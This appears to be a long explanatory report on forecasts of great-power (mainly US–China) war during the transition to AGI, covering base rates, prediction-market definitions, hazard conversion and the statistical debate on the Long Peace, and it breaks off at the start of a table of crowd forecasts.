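# Estimates of great-power war probability during the transition to AGI

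## What are these estimates, and how should one be read?

Forecasters, scholars, security officials, traders and AI analysts have estimated the probability that two great powers will fight each other in the years when artificial general intelligence (AGI) may arrive. A great power is a state with global military reach, which in these estimates mainly means the United States, China or Russia. A great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of two such states, above a threshold defined in each source, usually a number of deaths. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. The transition to AGI runs from now until shortly after such systems exist. Where a calculation needs an end date, this report uses five years after their arrival.

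Most of these estimates concern war between the United States and China. Their methods differ so much that two estimates often measure different things. Interpreting them requires some background, one formula and a few distinctions.

### Why the question arose

Over the past decade, relations between the United States and China went from an apparent, if fragile, partnership to open hostility, according to Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait*. The most likely flashpoint is Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims. The United States takes no position on who has sovereignty over it. American law commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms and to maintain the US capacity to resist an attack on the island, but it does not oblige the United States to fight, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Confrontation Over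 Taiwan*. For decades presidents have declined to say whether they would. This policy, known as strategic ambiguity, matters a good deal for the calculations below. The 2025 US National Security Strategy, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan* (2026), still calls deterring a conflict over the island "a priority".

Taiwan also makes the hardware that AI runs on. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, produces more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, which are used in both AI systems and modern weapons, according to *How Taiwan came to dominate the global chip industry* (Klingler-Vidra, 2026). Its share of the wider contract chipmaking market, which includes older and simpler chips, reached a record 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (Focus Taiwan, 2026). The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.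 So a dispute that began in the 1940s over territory and legitimacy is now also about AI hardware.

Another fear is that AGI itself could shift military power quickly. *Great power conflict*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, sets out the basic worry that a country may strike first if it believes its rival is about to gain an overwhelming economic or military lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds several routes to war that need no such deliberate choice. Automated weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides might enter a confrontation believing they would win. And if one side's AI seemed likely to find the other's submarines and mobile launchers, or to build a missile shield without gaps, the other side could no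 longer trust its nuclear deterrent and might be quick to fire.

The same paper gives reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, which would make them unlikely to start a war over it. Both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons, so it would be extremely risky for either to bomb the other's data centres. Spies might erode any lead before it became decisive. AGI could also help keep the peace by monitoring arms agreements or correcting leaders' misjudgements. Rendall and colleagues think the overall effect on international relations is very hard to predict, although they do expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to lead to war. An estimate that accounts for AI therefore won't necessarily be higher than one that ignores it.

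In late 2026, forecasters still disagree about how close AGI is. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) puts the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a survey from April and May, the median expert gave 2050 as the date for AGI, assuming it arrives this century. A war forecast that stops at 2035 covers the whole transition if AGI arrives in 2028, but little more than a quarter of it if AGI arrives in 2050.

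### Where the numbers come from

The oldest method is to count the great-power wars in a stretch of history and divide by the number of years. This gives a base rate, which is how often an event happened in a chosen set of past cases. 80,000 Hours counts about two such wars per century over the past 500 years, or roughly 2% a year. The result depends on the period chosen and on which states the researcher counts as great powers, and it does not account for nuclear weapons or AI unless someone adjusts it.

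Crowd forecasts combine the probabilities of many people who stake points or reputation on being right. One example is *Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (2021) on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit a forecast. Every such question has a horizon, the date by which the event must happen, and resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether the answer was yes or no. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if the event occurs, so a price of 12 cents can be read as a chance of roughly 12%. Some projects recruit only superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate past predictions on short-range questions. Their record is best in geopolitics, but Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that over the previous 18 months they had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts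 had. This weakness matters for forecasts of war during the arrival of AGI, which require judgement about both geopolitics and AI.

Expert surveys collect judgments about war from historians, political scientists, officials or retired officers. In some surveys each respondent gives a probability, while in others respondents say only whether they expect a war, and those answers need more careful interpretation. 80,000 Hours notes that surveys asking for the probability of major war are surprisingly scarce.

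Financial prices and risk indexes give indirect evidence. Investors who grow more afraid of a war over Taiwan will pay less for assets it would ruin, and an index can track how often newspapers write about military threats. To get a probability from either, an analyst has to assume how much a war would cost, or how news coverage relates to danger.

Finally, AI researchers and strategists write scenarios and build models of the transition itself. A scenario describes one course of events and may include a war without an estimate of its probability. A model usually starts from an ordinary yearly risk of war and applies an AI multiplier, the factor by which its author assumes AI raises or lowers that risk. Some analysts give conditional forecasts, such as the probability of war given that AGI exists, and a reader has to combine these with a view on when, or whether, AGI will exist.

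### A share of experts is not a probability

News reports on surveys often have the form "70% of experts expect a war". The 70% is the share of experts who think war is likely, not the probability of war.

If ten experts each put the chance of war at 55%, all ten would answer yes to "Do you expect a war?" because they consider war more likely than not. The survey result would be that 100% of experts expect war, even though each puts the chance at only 55%. If all ten lowered their estimates to 45%, that share would fall to zero.

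If 70% of experts say they expect war, and "expect" means "think more likely than not", the group's average probability of war could be anywhere between 35% and 85%. For example, the average is 41.5% if seven experts put the probability at 55% and three put it at 10%, but 80% if the seven put it at 95% and the three at 45%. Even this range is uncertain, because respondents may take "expect" to mean something stronger or weaker, and many surveys offer choices such as "somewhat likely" that people interpret differently.

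One survey can report both shares of people and probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's results, the share of experts who predicted that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years was 57.5%. The median expert also gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the survey's panel would agree that AGI exists. The 80% is a probability even though the event is itself about a share of people.

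### Putting forecasts on one scale

A 10% chance of war by 2030 and a 20% chance by 2050 are hard to compare as they stand, because the second allows many more years for a war to begin. The remedy is to convert each into an annual hazard, the rate of the event per year. Write P for the probability of at least one war within the horizon, T for the length of the horizon in years and h for the annual hazard. Then

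P = 1 − exp(−hT)

and, turned round,

h = −ln(1 − P) / T

The formula follows from a constant hazard, h. The chance of war in a brief interval is then h times the interval's length, and the chance of peace is one minus that. Multiplying the chances of peace across all the intervals in T years gives exp(−hT), so the chance of war within T years is 1 − exp(−hT).

In November 2025, the Metaculus forecast of a war between the United States and China before 2035 was 15%, with just over nine years to go. That left a 0.85 chance of no such war. Taking the natural logarithm of 0.85, which is −0.1625, dropping the minus sign and dividing by nine gives a hazard of about 1.8% a year. The same 15% over 24 years would give a hazard of only 0.7% a year.

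Dividing 15% by nine gives 1.7%, which is close enough for most purposes. This shortcut fails when the probability over the whole period is high. 80,000 Hours notes that a 2% yearly risk gives about an 80% chance of at least one war in 80 years. Dividing that 80% by 80 gives 1% a year, half the original rate, because division doesn't account for the possibility of more than one war in the period.

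The formula assumes a constant rate, but 80,000 Hours says that real risk is neither constant nor independent from one year to the next. The assumption is especially doubtful for the transition to AGI. A forecaster who gives a 15% chance of war over nine years may have in mind a steady 1.8% a year, or 1% a year for seven years followed by 4.6% a year for two dangerous years around the arrival of AGI. Both come to 15%, so readers can't tell from the published number which the forecaster meant. An annual hazard is best read as an average that makes different horizons comparable, not as a prediction for any particular year.

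### Taiwan, a US–China war, and a war caused by AI

People discussing this subject often conflate a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a direct war between the United States and China, and a war caused by AI. These events overlap, but each can happen without the others.

If China attacked Taiwan, the United States might stay out, a possibility that its policy of strategic ambiguity leaves open. An estimate of the probability of a US–China war therefore has to combine the chance of an attack with the chance that the United States would respond by fighting, and then add the chance of a war that starts some other way. To use invented numbers, suppose there is a 20% chance that China attacks Taiwan within ten years, and a 40% chance that the United States fights if it does. The chance of a US–China war over Taiwan is then 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%. Suppose also that, if China does not attack Taiwan, there is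 a 3% chance that the two countries fight over something else, such as a collision at sea that escalates. This adds 0.80 × 0.03, or 2.4%. The total is 10.4%, so quoting the 20% as the chance of a US–China war would overstate it nearly twofold.

The total depends heavily on whether the United States would fight. With the chance of an attack held at 20%, a 10% probability that the United States fights gives a total of 4.4%, and an 80% probability gives 18.4%. The two inputs also affect each other. If Beijing becomes more certain that American forces would intervene, it has more reason not to attack, so a higher probability of intervention should usually mean a lower probability of attack. An analyst who takes one figure from a prediction market and the other from a survey of experts may be multiplying two probabilities that nobody believes at the same time. The definition of "attack" also matters,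 because a market on a full invasion may not count a blockade.

Whether AI causes a war is a separate question from the other two. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that most AI forecasts assume a conflict with China would be largely about AI, whereas China might move against Taiwan for older reasons before either government takes AGI seriously. Such a war would occur during the transition to AGI and disrupt the supply of chips, but AI would not have caused it. AI could also cause a war in which no one attacks Taiwan, for example if a country struck a rival's data centres to stop its AI programme.

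To estimate AI's part, an analyst has to compare the probability of war with and without competition over AI. If the 10.4% in the example would have been 8% without that competition, then AI accounts for the other 2.4 percentage points. But nobody can observe the world without the competition, and wars tend to have several causes. Forecasters can write rules for deciding whether Chinese troops landed or American ships opened fire. It is much harder to write rules for deciding whether a war was about AI, so estimates for an AI-caused war depend more on the analyst's assumptions than estimates for the other two events do.

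## What counts as a great-power war?

A forecast of war gives the probability that events will meet a written definition. Some definitions require 10 million deaths, while others require none. Two forecasts can therefore differ even if the forecasters agree about what is likely to happen, because they define "war" differently.

### How the datasets draw the line

The academic project Correlates of War catalogues wars since 1816. Sarkees (2023), in *Inter-state Wars (Version 4.0)*, defines an inter-state war as sustained combat between the organised armed forces of states that kills at least 1,000 combatants within twelve months. Both sides must be capable of effective resistance, which excludes massacres. A state counts as a participant if it commits 1,000 troops or suffers 100 battle deaths. Correlates of War's *COW War Data, 1816* (2010) applies the same thresholds to the battles between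 each pair of states, so two members of opposing coalitions whose forces never meet are not counted as at war with each other.

The project also keeps a list of major powers, currently the United States, Britain, France, Russia, China, Germany and Japan. China joined the list in 1950, and India isn't on it.

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) uses a much lower threshold. The *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* (Pettersson 2026) defines an armed conflict as a dispute over government or territory in which armed force between two parties, at least one of them a government, causes at least 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year. A conflict that causes at least 1,000 such deaths in a year counts as a war. UCDP includes civilians killed in crossfire or bombardment, whereas the Correlates of War threshold for inter-state wars covers only combatants. Because UCDP counts deaths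 by calendar year, a dispute that kills 30 people between November and February does not qualify as an armed conflict if neither year reaches 25.

Researchers use the term "militarized disputes" for confrontations short of war in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Our World in Data notes that the Correlates of War data on these disputes include cases in which no one died.

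### Korea, the Ussuri River and Galwan

Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea from late 1950 until 1953. The Correlates of War project counts this as a war between major powers, but only because its list of major powers adds China in 1950, the year China entered the fighting. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) treats it as a war between North and South Korea, with China and the United States as secondary parties on opposite sides. A secondary party is a state that sends troops to support one of the main opponents. UCDP doesn't pair secondary parties with each other, so a search of its data for a war between China and the United States would find none. A war over Taiwan could be recorded the same way, as China against Taiwan with the United States as a secondary party.

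In 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and clashes spread along the border for months. Estimates of the dead vary widely but stay below 1,000. Correlates of War therefore classifies the fighting as a militarized dispute rather than a war, and Uppsala's researchers record it as an armed conflict below the level of war. A list of great-power wars based on either dataset's threshold for war omits this fighting between two nuclear-armed states.

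The clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers in the Galwan Valley in June 2020 was smaller still, and the soldiers fought largely hand to hand. It can still count in the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), whose codebook includes sticks and stones as arms. UCDP's best estimate for the year is 25 deaths, with a range of 25 to 26, and 25 is the minimum for it to record a conflict. Correlates of War's list of inter-state wars stops at 2007, but under its rules Galwan would be a dispute rather than a war, and not one between two major powers. The legal threshold is lower, since an international armed conflict requires only a resort to armed force between states. *International armed conflict between India and China*, an entry in RULAC's database of conflicts classified under international law, applies that standard and includes the border dispute.

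### The wording of live questions

The Metaculus question "Will there be a US-China war before 2035?" belongs to a series on nuclear risk. Another question in the series, *China-India War by 2035*, defines war as fighting between the two countries that causes "at least 1,000 battle-related deaths", both sides combined, within one calendar year. It uses Uppsala's definition of battle-related deaths and excludes battles between one country and the other's allies. The comparisons below assume that the US–China question has the same threshold. A Chinese invasion that killed 50,000 Taiwanese soldiers would then not count if fighting between Chinese and American forces had killed only 900 people.

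Metaculus' *Will armed conflicts between the United States and the People's Republic of China...?* (2021) asks whether such conflicts will "lead to at least 100 deaths" before 2050, a threshold that the sinking of one destroyer could meet.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will there have been a World War III?* is at the other extreme. In 2024, 36 forecasters put the probability at 10%. Metaculus defines world war in a similar question ending in 2050, and Manifold's *When will "World War Three" start?* reproduces that definition. At least 10 million people must die, and the countries involved must have 30% of the world's economic output or half its population. The United States and China together produce about a third of world output, adjusted for price differences, so a war between them could qualify with no one else involved, but only if it killed at least 10 million people. A forecaster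 at the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) thought there was "maybe" a 50% chance that a US–China or Russia–NATO war would kill that many. The wording of the post-AGI question, "will there have been", covers a war fought before AGI arrives as well as one fought after it.

Polymarket, a prediction market, has a contract on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2026. According to Struct's *Will China invade Taiwan by end of 2026?*, the contract requires "a military offensive intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan, and only inhabited islands count. Kinmen, a group of islands that Taiwan governs, lies within a few kilometres of the Chinese coast. If China tried to seize Kinmen, the contract would pay out even if the United States did nothing, no one died and the attack failed. An attack on Pratas, a more remote island with a Taiwanese garrison but no permanent residents,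 could lead to a dispute over whether the island counts as inhabited.

The examples below show how hypothetical events would be classified if each took place within a single calendar year and before the relevant deadline. None would count as a world war.

| Event | US–China war | 100 US–China deaths | Invasion of Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| China seizes Kinmen and the United States stays out | No | No | Yes |
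| American and Chinese warships fight, and 300 sailors die | No | Yes | No |
| China invades Taiwan, and 5,000 people die in fighting between Chinese and American forces | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| China blockades Taiwan, and no one dies | No | No | Doubtful |
| American and Chinese drones destroy each other at sea, and no one dies | No | No | No |

The choice of states can matter as much as the number of deaths. Barnett (2020) asked Metaculus users *When will be the next "Great Power" war?* Schneider and Pradyu, in *War between the US and China*, at first cited the answer as even odds of a US–China war by 2050. A reader pointed out that the question covered any war between two of the world's ten biggest military spenders, a group that then included Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. Metaculus later resolved the question with the date 21 April 2024, although the United States, China and Russia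 had not gone to war with one another. This was probably because new figures released at about that time ranked Ukraine eighth in military spending, which would have made its two-year-old war with Russia count as a "great power" war.

### Why one forecast was 15% and the other 49%

In November 2025, Metaculus gave a 15% chance of a US–China war before 2035, which is equivalent to an annual hazard of about 1.8%, as calculated earlier. It also gave a 49% chance of at least 100 deaths in a US–China conflict before 2050, which is equivalent to 2.8% a year over 24 years. The second probability is more than three times the first, but because it covers a longer period, the yearly risk it implies is only about 1.6 times as high.

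Extending the 1.8% hazard to 2050 gives a 35% chance of war by then. The longer horizon therefore accounts for about 20 of the 34 percentage points between the forecasts, but not the other 14.

If the lower threshold explains all of those 14, almost two in three US–China clashes that killed 100 people would go on to kill 1,000 within a calendar year. Some evidence suggests that forecasters do expect such clashes to grow. In an essay from late 2021, Beck compared Metaculus forecasts for China's possible opponents. The chance of a deadly clash before 2024 was 39% with India and 8% with the United States, but the forecasts of war by 2035 were only 6 points apart. Forecasters evidently thought that a fight with the United States was more likely to grow than one in the Himalayas, which would probably stay small. But the reader who corrected Schneider and Pradyu argued that war deaths are heavy-tailed,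 meaning that a few wars cause most of the deaths and most conflicts are far smaller. By that reasoning, much of the probability of a US–China conflict lies between 100 and 25,000 deaths.

The threshold matters much more in a different comparison. Metaculus also had a question on a US–China war before 2050, the same horizon as the 100-death question, and the forecast was also 15%. Compared with the 49% forecast on the 100-death question, this implies that only about three in ten clashes would become wars. But the two 15% forecasts are hard to reconcile, since together they leave no risk of a first war between 2035 and 2050. They probably conflict because different people made them. The 2035 question had 575 forecasters and the 2050 question had 60.

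Another question shows how much the choice of forecasters can matter. In *US-China war before 2035?*, the Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) asked for the probability of that war if the United States says it would use nuclear weapons to defend Taiwan, and if it doesn't. The 22 respondents gave about 5% in both cases, or 0.6% a year, which is a third of the main question's hazard for the same event and deadline. Some of those answers may have been out of date, because the main question itself had stood at 9% in December 2024, according to Metaculus. Even so, the difference between these two groups is larger than the one left to explain. Forecasts also vary a good deal within a single question. In January 2025, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts on the 100-death question ran from 25% to 53%, or a hazard of 1.2% to 3% a year.

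Forecasters may also expect the danger to grow. If the threshold and the choice of forecasters made no difference, the hazard after 2035 would have to be about 3.4% a year to raise the cumulative probability from 15% to 49%. Someone who expects AGI in the late 2030s and thinks it will be destabilising might expect a hazard that high.

So the longer horizon probably explains more than half of the gap, but dividing up the rest would require asking the same people about both thresholds at both dates.

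### Conflict without a body count

Yan Xuetong, an international relations scholar at Tsinghua University, expects the risk of direct war between China and the United States to stay low until 2035. In Yan (2026), *China-U.S. relations in 2035 according to Yan Xuetong*, the contest moves into cyberspace, AI and AGI. If that is right, death counts will miss much of the contest. Taking territory eventually requires sending people, some of whom die, but a state that wants to hold back a rival's AI can target chips, power supplies, data or trained models, and may not need to kill anyone.

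A blockade of Taiwan, for example, could cut off most of the world's advanced chips without a shot being fired, in which case neither Correlates of War nor UCDP would record a war. The United Nations' definition of aggression does include blockades, and a Metaculus question relies on that definition. According to the version of the rule in Manifold's *AI Warning Signs*, the question requires a state to commit or threaten aggression before 2030 "explicitly due to" another state's AI advances. Manifold traders, who bet play money, gave this a 59% chance, perhaps because a threat is enough. But if Beijing blockaded Taiwan partly to deny the United States chips, and justified it as a matter of sovereignty, the blockade would not count.

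Cyberattacks and covert sabotage are even harder to count, for example if malware wrecks a training run or an unexplained fire disables a data centre. Manifold's *Will the US and China be at war by July 4th?* explicitly excludes cyber warfare. A bomb at an electricity substation would qualify as armed force in Uppsala's data, but the attack would still have to cause 25 deaths, and coders would have to verify the deaths and attribute them to a party. The attack may never be recorded if neither government admits to anything.

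Automation weakens the link between the scale of fighting and the number of deaths. Scholars chose death thresholds for war when destroying a warship usually killed much of its crew. If two navies can lose hundreds of uncrewed vessels without a casualty, clashes could become more common while the measured probability of "war" falls.

Proxy wars present the opposite problem, since they can kill many people without direct fighting between great powers. At least 94,700 people died in the war between Russia and Ukraine in 2025, according to Uppsala University's *Record number of conflicts between states*. The United States has armed Ukraine, but under Uppsala's rules a state becomes a warring party only by sending troops. The United States would also not count as a warring party if it supplied Taiwan with weapons, intelligence and AI targeting software but sent no troops.

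A war fought openly over AI might not fit Uppsala's definition either, however many people died, because the dispute must concern government or territory. Read literally, that would exclude an American strike on Chinese data centres to stop an AGI programme. A war over Taiwan would easily qualify as a territorial dispute, even if chips were the main motive. According to the codebook, its categories reveal "nothing about why the parties are fighting".

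## What does the history of war suggest on its own?

The simplest forecast is that great powers will keep fighting each other as often as they have in the past. 80,000 Hours counts two great-power wars a century, which amounts to a risk of 2% a year. At that rate, the chance of going 80 years without such a war is 0.98 to the power of 80, or 20%, so the chance of at least one is 80%.

If the risk of great-power war had stayed at 2% a year since the Second World War ended 81 years ago, the chance of avoiding one until now would have been only about one in five. Either the great powers have been moderately lucky or the risk has fallen, and scholars disagree about which.

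### Which wars, and since when?

The 2% comes from lists of "general wars". The political scientist Jack Levy found ten of them in 500 years. He defined a general war as one that involves at least two-thirds of the great powers and kills more than 1,000 soldiers per million people. For the combined population of the United States and China, that would mean about 1.7 million battle deaths. The Crimean War of the 1850s, in which Britain and France fought Russia, doesn't qualify because only three of the five great powers took part. So the 2% rate is for wars far larger than the war with 1,000 deaths that many forecasts cover. Smaller great-power wars have been more frequent, and the last, in Korea, ended in 1953.

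Scholars also disagree about which wars count as general wars. The seven studies Levy compared average 1.5 a century, partly because one of them leaves out the Second World War. At that rate, or 1.5% a year, 80 years without a general war had a 30% chance.

The starting date can matter more. Levy's list has no general war between Waterloo and 1914, so a count that begins in 1815 gives half the rate of one that goes back 500 years.

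| Period counted | General wars | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last 500 years | 10 | 2.0% | 80% |
| Since 1815 | 2 | 0.9% | 53% |
| Since 1914 | 2 | 1.8% | 76% |
| Since 1945 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is not credible, but the others are all defensible. Even the longest count has only ten events in 500 years, which gives a usual 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 3.7% a year. The gap before 1914 is also a warning, since it was longer than the present one and ended in the First World War.

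### Did the risk fall after 1945?

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that many kinds of violence have declined over the long run. In *After the Hemoclysm*, a review and reanalysis of the debate, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out that Pinker's case about war rests mostly on two recent periods, the "Long Peace" after 1945 (the historian John Gaddis's phrase) and the calmer period since the Cold War. Scholars who think the risk of war fell usually credit nuclear deterrence, the spread of democracy, growing trade and international institutions. Democracy explains the least about peace among the great powers, because neither the Soviet Union nor China was a democracy.

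The statistical replies all start from the heavy tail of war deaths, which means that decades without an enormous war may tell us little.

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts from the last 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people, including civil wars and some mass killings by dictatorships. Cirillo and Taleb tested whether large conflicts since 1500 arrived at random at a constant rate, and found no trend. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied enormously, so sixty years without one is unremarkable. Cirillo and Taleb sometimes write as if this refuted Pinker's claim that violence has declined, but their test supports only their more careful conclusion, that the data favour neither side.

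Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analyzed the 95 wars between states that the Correlates of War project records from 1823 to 2003. Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began once every 2.7 years between 1914 and 1939, but once every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003. To see whether chance could produce the later lull, Clauset kept each war's starting year and repeatedly drew its size at random from the whole record. In 62% of these simulated histories, at least one 64-year stretch had five or fewer large wars, as 1940 to 2003 did. The same unchanging model gives a 43% chance per century of a war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

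The 62% is the chance of finding such a calm somewhere in 181 years, which is the right figure for someone who noticed the calm first and then asked about it. But the atomic bomb gave people a reason to expect a change in 1945 in particular. If large wars occurred at random at their average rate for the whole period, 24 in 181 years, a 64-year stretch chosen in advance would have about a 15% chance of being so calm. This is weak evidence of a change, as 15% is well above the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance.

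Clauset extended the simulations beyond 2003, with large wars continuing at the slower post-war pace, and found that the peace would have to last about another 100 years to reach that level. In an interview with the magazine Nautilus, Clauset gave a range of 100 to 140 years and added that a model with information about who fought, where and why might shorten the wait. If there had been no large wars after 2003, the wait would have been only a few decades shorter. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since ruled that out.

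The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar answer with a shorter argument. According to the Mershon Center's *An End to War?*, a summary of his project at Ohio State University, the world would need 150 years without a war on the scale of the world wars before anyone could establish a trend. As before, the arithmetic is 0.98 to the power of 150, which is just under 5%. Counting from 1945, the 150 years would end in about 2095. In his book *Only the Dead* (2019), Braumoeller also measured how often pairs of states that could plausibly fight used force against each other. By that measure, the Cold War was more violent than any period since 1800 except the world wars, and the rate fell only around the end of the Cold War.

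The risk may still have fallen. Large wars are so rare that the tests could easily miss a real decline, and Clauset says they rule out only a dramatic one. Other statisticians have found signs of change, some of them in the same data. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modelled the sizes of all 95 wars rather than concentrating on the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely date of a shift towards smaller wars. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan, Knight and colleagues, 2019) also found a change around 1950, and others around the 1830s, 1910 and 1994.

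The exact date of the break is uncertain. In an earlier analysis on a University of Oslo blog, Nils Lid Hjort looked only at the larger wars and found the sharpest break in 1965. The difference between the wars before and after that date had a p-value of 0.007, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. But Hjort had first searched for the date with the greatest contrast, which makes a small p-value more likely. A more general test for change was not significant, and a version weighted to detect a single break gave a p-value of 0.06.

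Better data may matter more than better statistical tests. The Correlates of War list leaves out early wars unless Britain or France recognised both sides as states, so China appears to be at peace until 1884, after both Opium Wars. Spagat and colleagues used a newer dataset, Project Mars, which lists 252 conventional wars between 1800 and 2011. Most of the added wars are in the nineteenth century. With them included, that century looks much less peaceful, and the rate of new wars drops sharply after 1950. The researchers suggest the drop came then because American and Soviet leaders learned from the Korean War that they could fight limited wars, and that trying to overturn the status quo by force was very risky.

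One objection is that modern medicine saves soldiers who would once have died of their wounds, so some of the decline in battle deaths only means that fewer wounds are fatal. Spagat and colleagues reply that battle deaths also exclude soldiers who died of disease, once a far larger group, which hides part of the decline.

Conventional war has probably become less frequent since 1950, but it is much less clear what this means for great powers. In Clauset's data, a new war starts every 1.91 years on average, or about 52 a century, and only about two of those would be general wars. If general wars had become impossible in 1945, the number of wars would have fallen by about 4%, which no test could detect. War among smaller states could also decline without changing the risk of war between the United States and China. Clauset suggests that peace in Europe may instead have been offset by more wars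 elsewhere.

Even the assumption that wars start at a constant rate is disputed. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (2023) found that the gaps between conflicts from 1816 to 2014 also have a heavy tail, overall and for individual pairs of states. If so, the risk of conflict between two states falls the longer they stay at peace and jumps after a clash. A flat 2% would then be too high in quiet decades and too low just after a clash.

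### Clare's 45% and one in three

Stephen Clare, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, had earlier tried to turn this unresolved debate into a forecast. In an essay on the durability of the Long Peace, Clare compared the hypothesis that the risk had stayed at 2% a year with the hypothesis that it had fallen by 80%, to 0.4%. Before accounting for the 77 years of peace since 1945, Clare gave the first a 65% chance of being true and the second 35%.

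With a steady 2% annual chance of war, 77 years of peace has a 21% probability, compared with 73% if the annual chance is 0.4%. The peace is three and a half times as likely under the second hypothesis, so Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, reverses the weights to 35% and 65%. Over the following 77 years, the first hypothesis implies a 79% chance of war and the second 27%. The weighted average is 45%, which is Clare's estimate for direct great-power war before 2100.

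When Clare varied the starting weights, the estimate rose to 55% with 80% on constant risk and fell to 35% with 40%. The assumed size of the decline matters even more. The same calculation gives 65% if peace-promoting changes only halved the risk, and 29% if they cut it by 95%. No dataset shows which of these is right. Clare had guessed 35% in the first essay of the same series.

Five forecasters from Samotsvety responded by putting the chance of direct great-power conflict this century at 23.5%, or about 0.3% a year. They had discussed, among other things, how nuclear weapons had changed leaders' incentives. Their estimate is slightly below the 27% that Clare's model would give if it were certain that the risk had fallen by 80%, so in effect they were more confident than Clare that the old base rate no longer applied.

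But the forecasters also gave a 25% chance of a war as bad as the Second World War or worse, compared with Clare's roughly 10%. A great-power war of that size can't be more likely than a great-power war of any size. The forecasters acknowledged the problem and said they were unsure whether the question covered only wars between great powers. If it covered every kind of war, the two numbers are barely compatible. The 25% still looks too high, because even if half of all great-power wars grew that large, about 13 of the 25 percentage points would have to come from other wars, such as civil wars. The nearest precedent is probably the Taiping Rebellion, which killed tens of millions in nineteenth-century China.

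In the 80,000 Hours profile, Clare puts the chance of a great-power war before 2050 at about one in three, which a footnote gives more exactly as 30%. Clare's earlier 45% estimate implies only 22% by that date. The profile's figure would be expected to be higher because it covers any conflict with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year that has the United States, China, Russia or India on each side. That definition includes six pairs of countries and much smaller wars. The 30% works out at about 1.3% a year from 2023, and the US–China share must be lower. The profile draws on crowd forecasts and current tensions as well as history, so its estimate is no longer a pure base rate.

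### Nuclear weapons and survivorship

More than four-fifths of the 500 years came before nuclear weapons. A leader in 1914 could hope to win a general war with tolerable losses, and a leader today has much less reason to. Yet the nuclear era is too short to estimate a separate rate from, and it was not uniformly safe. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, an American reconnaissance plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters carrying nuclear weapons took off to protect it. In a count of general wars, 1962 is as peaceful a year as 1995. 80,000 Hours also suggests that new weapons may have made great-power war less likely but deadlier, in which case a lower rate would not mean less danger overall.

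The historical record is also biased because only survivors can count wars. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in 1962, nobody would be calculating base rates now. As an extreme example, suppose the risk had stayed at 2% a year and half of all great-power wars since 1945 would have left no one to study them. Then 77 years of peace would occur in 46% of the histories that still contained researchers, compared with 21% of all histories, so the peace we observe would be weaker evidence that the risk had fallen. Half is surely too high, since most such wars would leave many people alive. The correction is therefore probably small, but it raises the estimated risk.

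### Why a base rate can't show what AI changes

No great power has yet had AGI, so the historical record contains no wars or years of peace with it. Analysts can start with the past rate of great-power war and adjust it for AI, but they have to use sources other than the historical record to decide the size and even the direction of the adjustment. Nuclear weapons are the nearest comparison, and after 81 years researchers still can't agree from war statistics alone whether they changed the rate.

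The transition to AGI may be much shorter than that. Suppose it lasts ten years, and that AI either leaves a 2% yearly risk unchanged or doubles it. The chance of a peaceful decade is 82% in the first case and 66% in the second. After ten years of peace, someone who had thought the two cases equally likely would be only 55% confident that AI had not doubled the risk.

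## What do crowd forecasts and prediction markets say?

Forecasters and traders can account for changes that a base rate leaves out. The Metaculus question *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) asked for the probability of an invasion by several dates. By November 2025, users had listed three developments that they thought mattered most to the question: China's new landing barges, Xi Jinping's re-election as party leader, and Taiwan's domestic politics. AI wasn't among them, so the crowd's figures probably reflect the ordinary dispute over Taiwan much more than any effect of AGI.

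Metaculus' *Will China engage in a full-scale blockade against Taiwan* (2023) covers the other main form of attack. Two markets also cover an invasion. Traders bet play money on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* and real money on a Polymarket contract, whose price and trading volume appear in Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?*

| Event | Source and date | Horizon | Probability | Forecasters or money traded | Annual hazard |
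|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Taiwan | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | Before 2028 | 10% | 886 | 5.0% |
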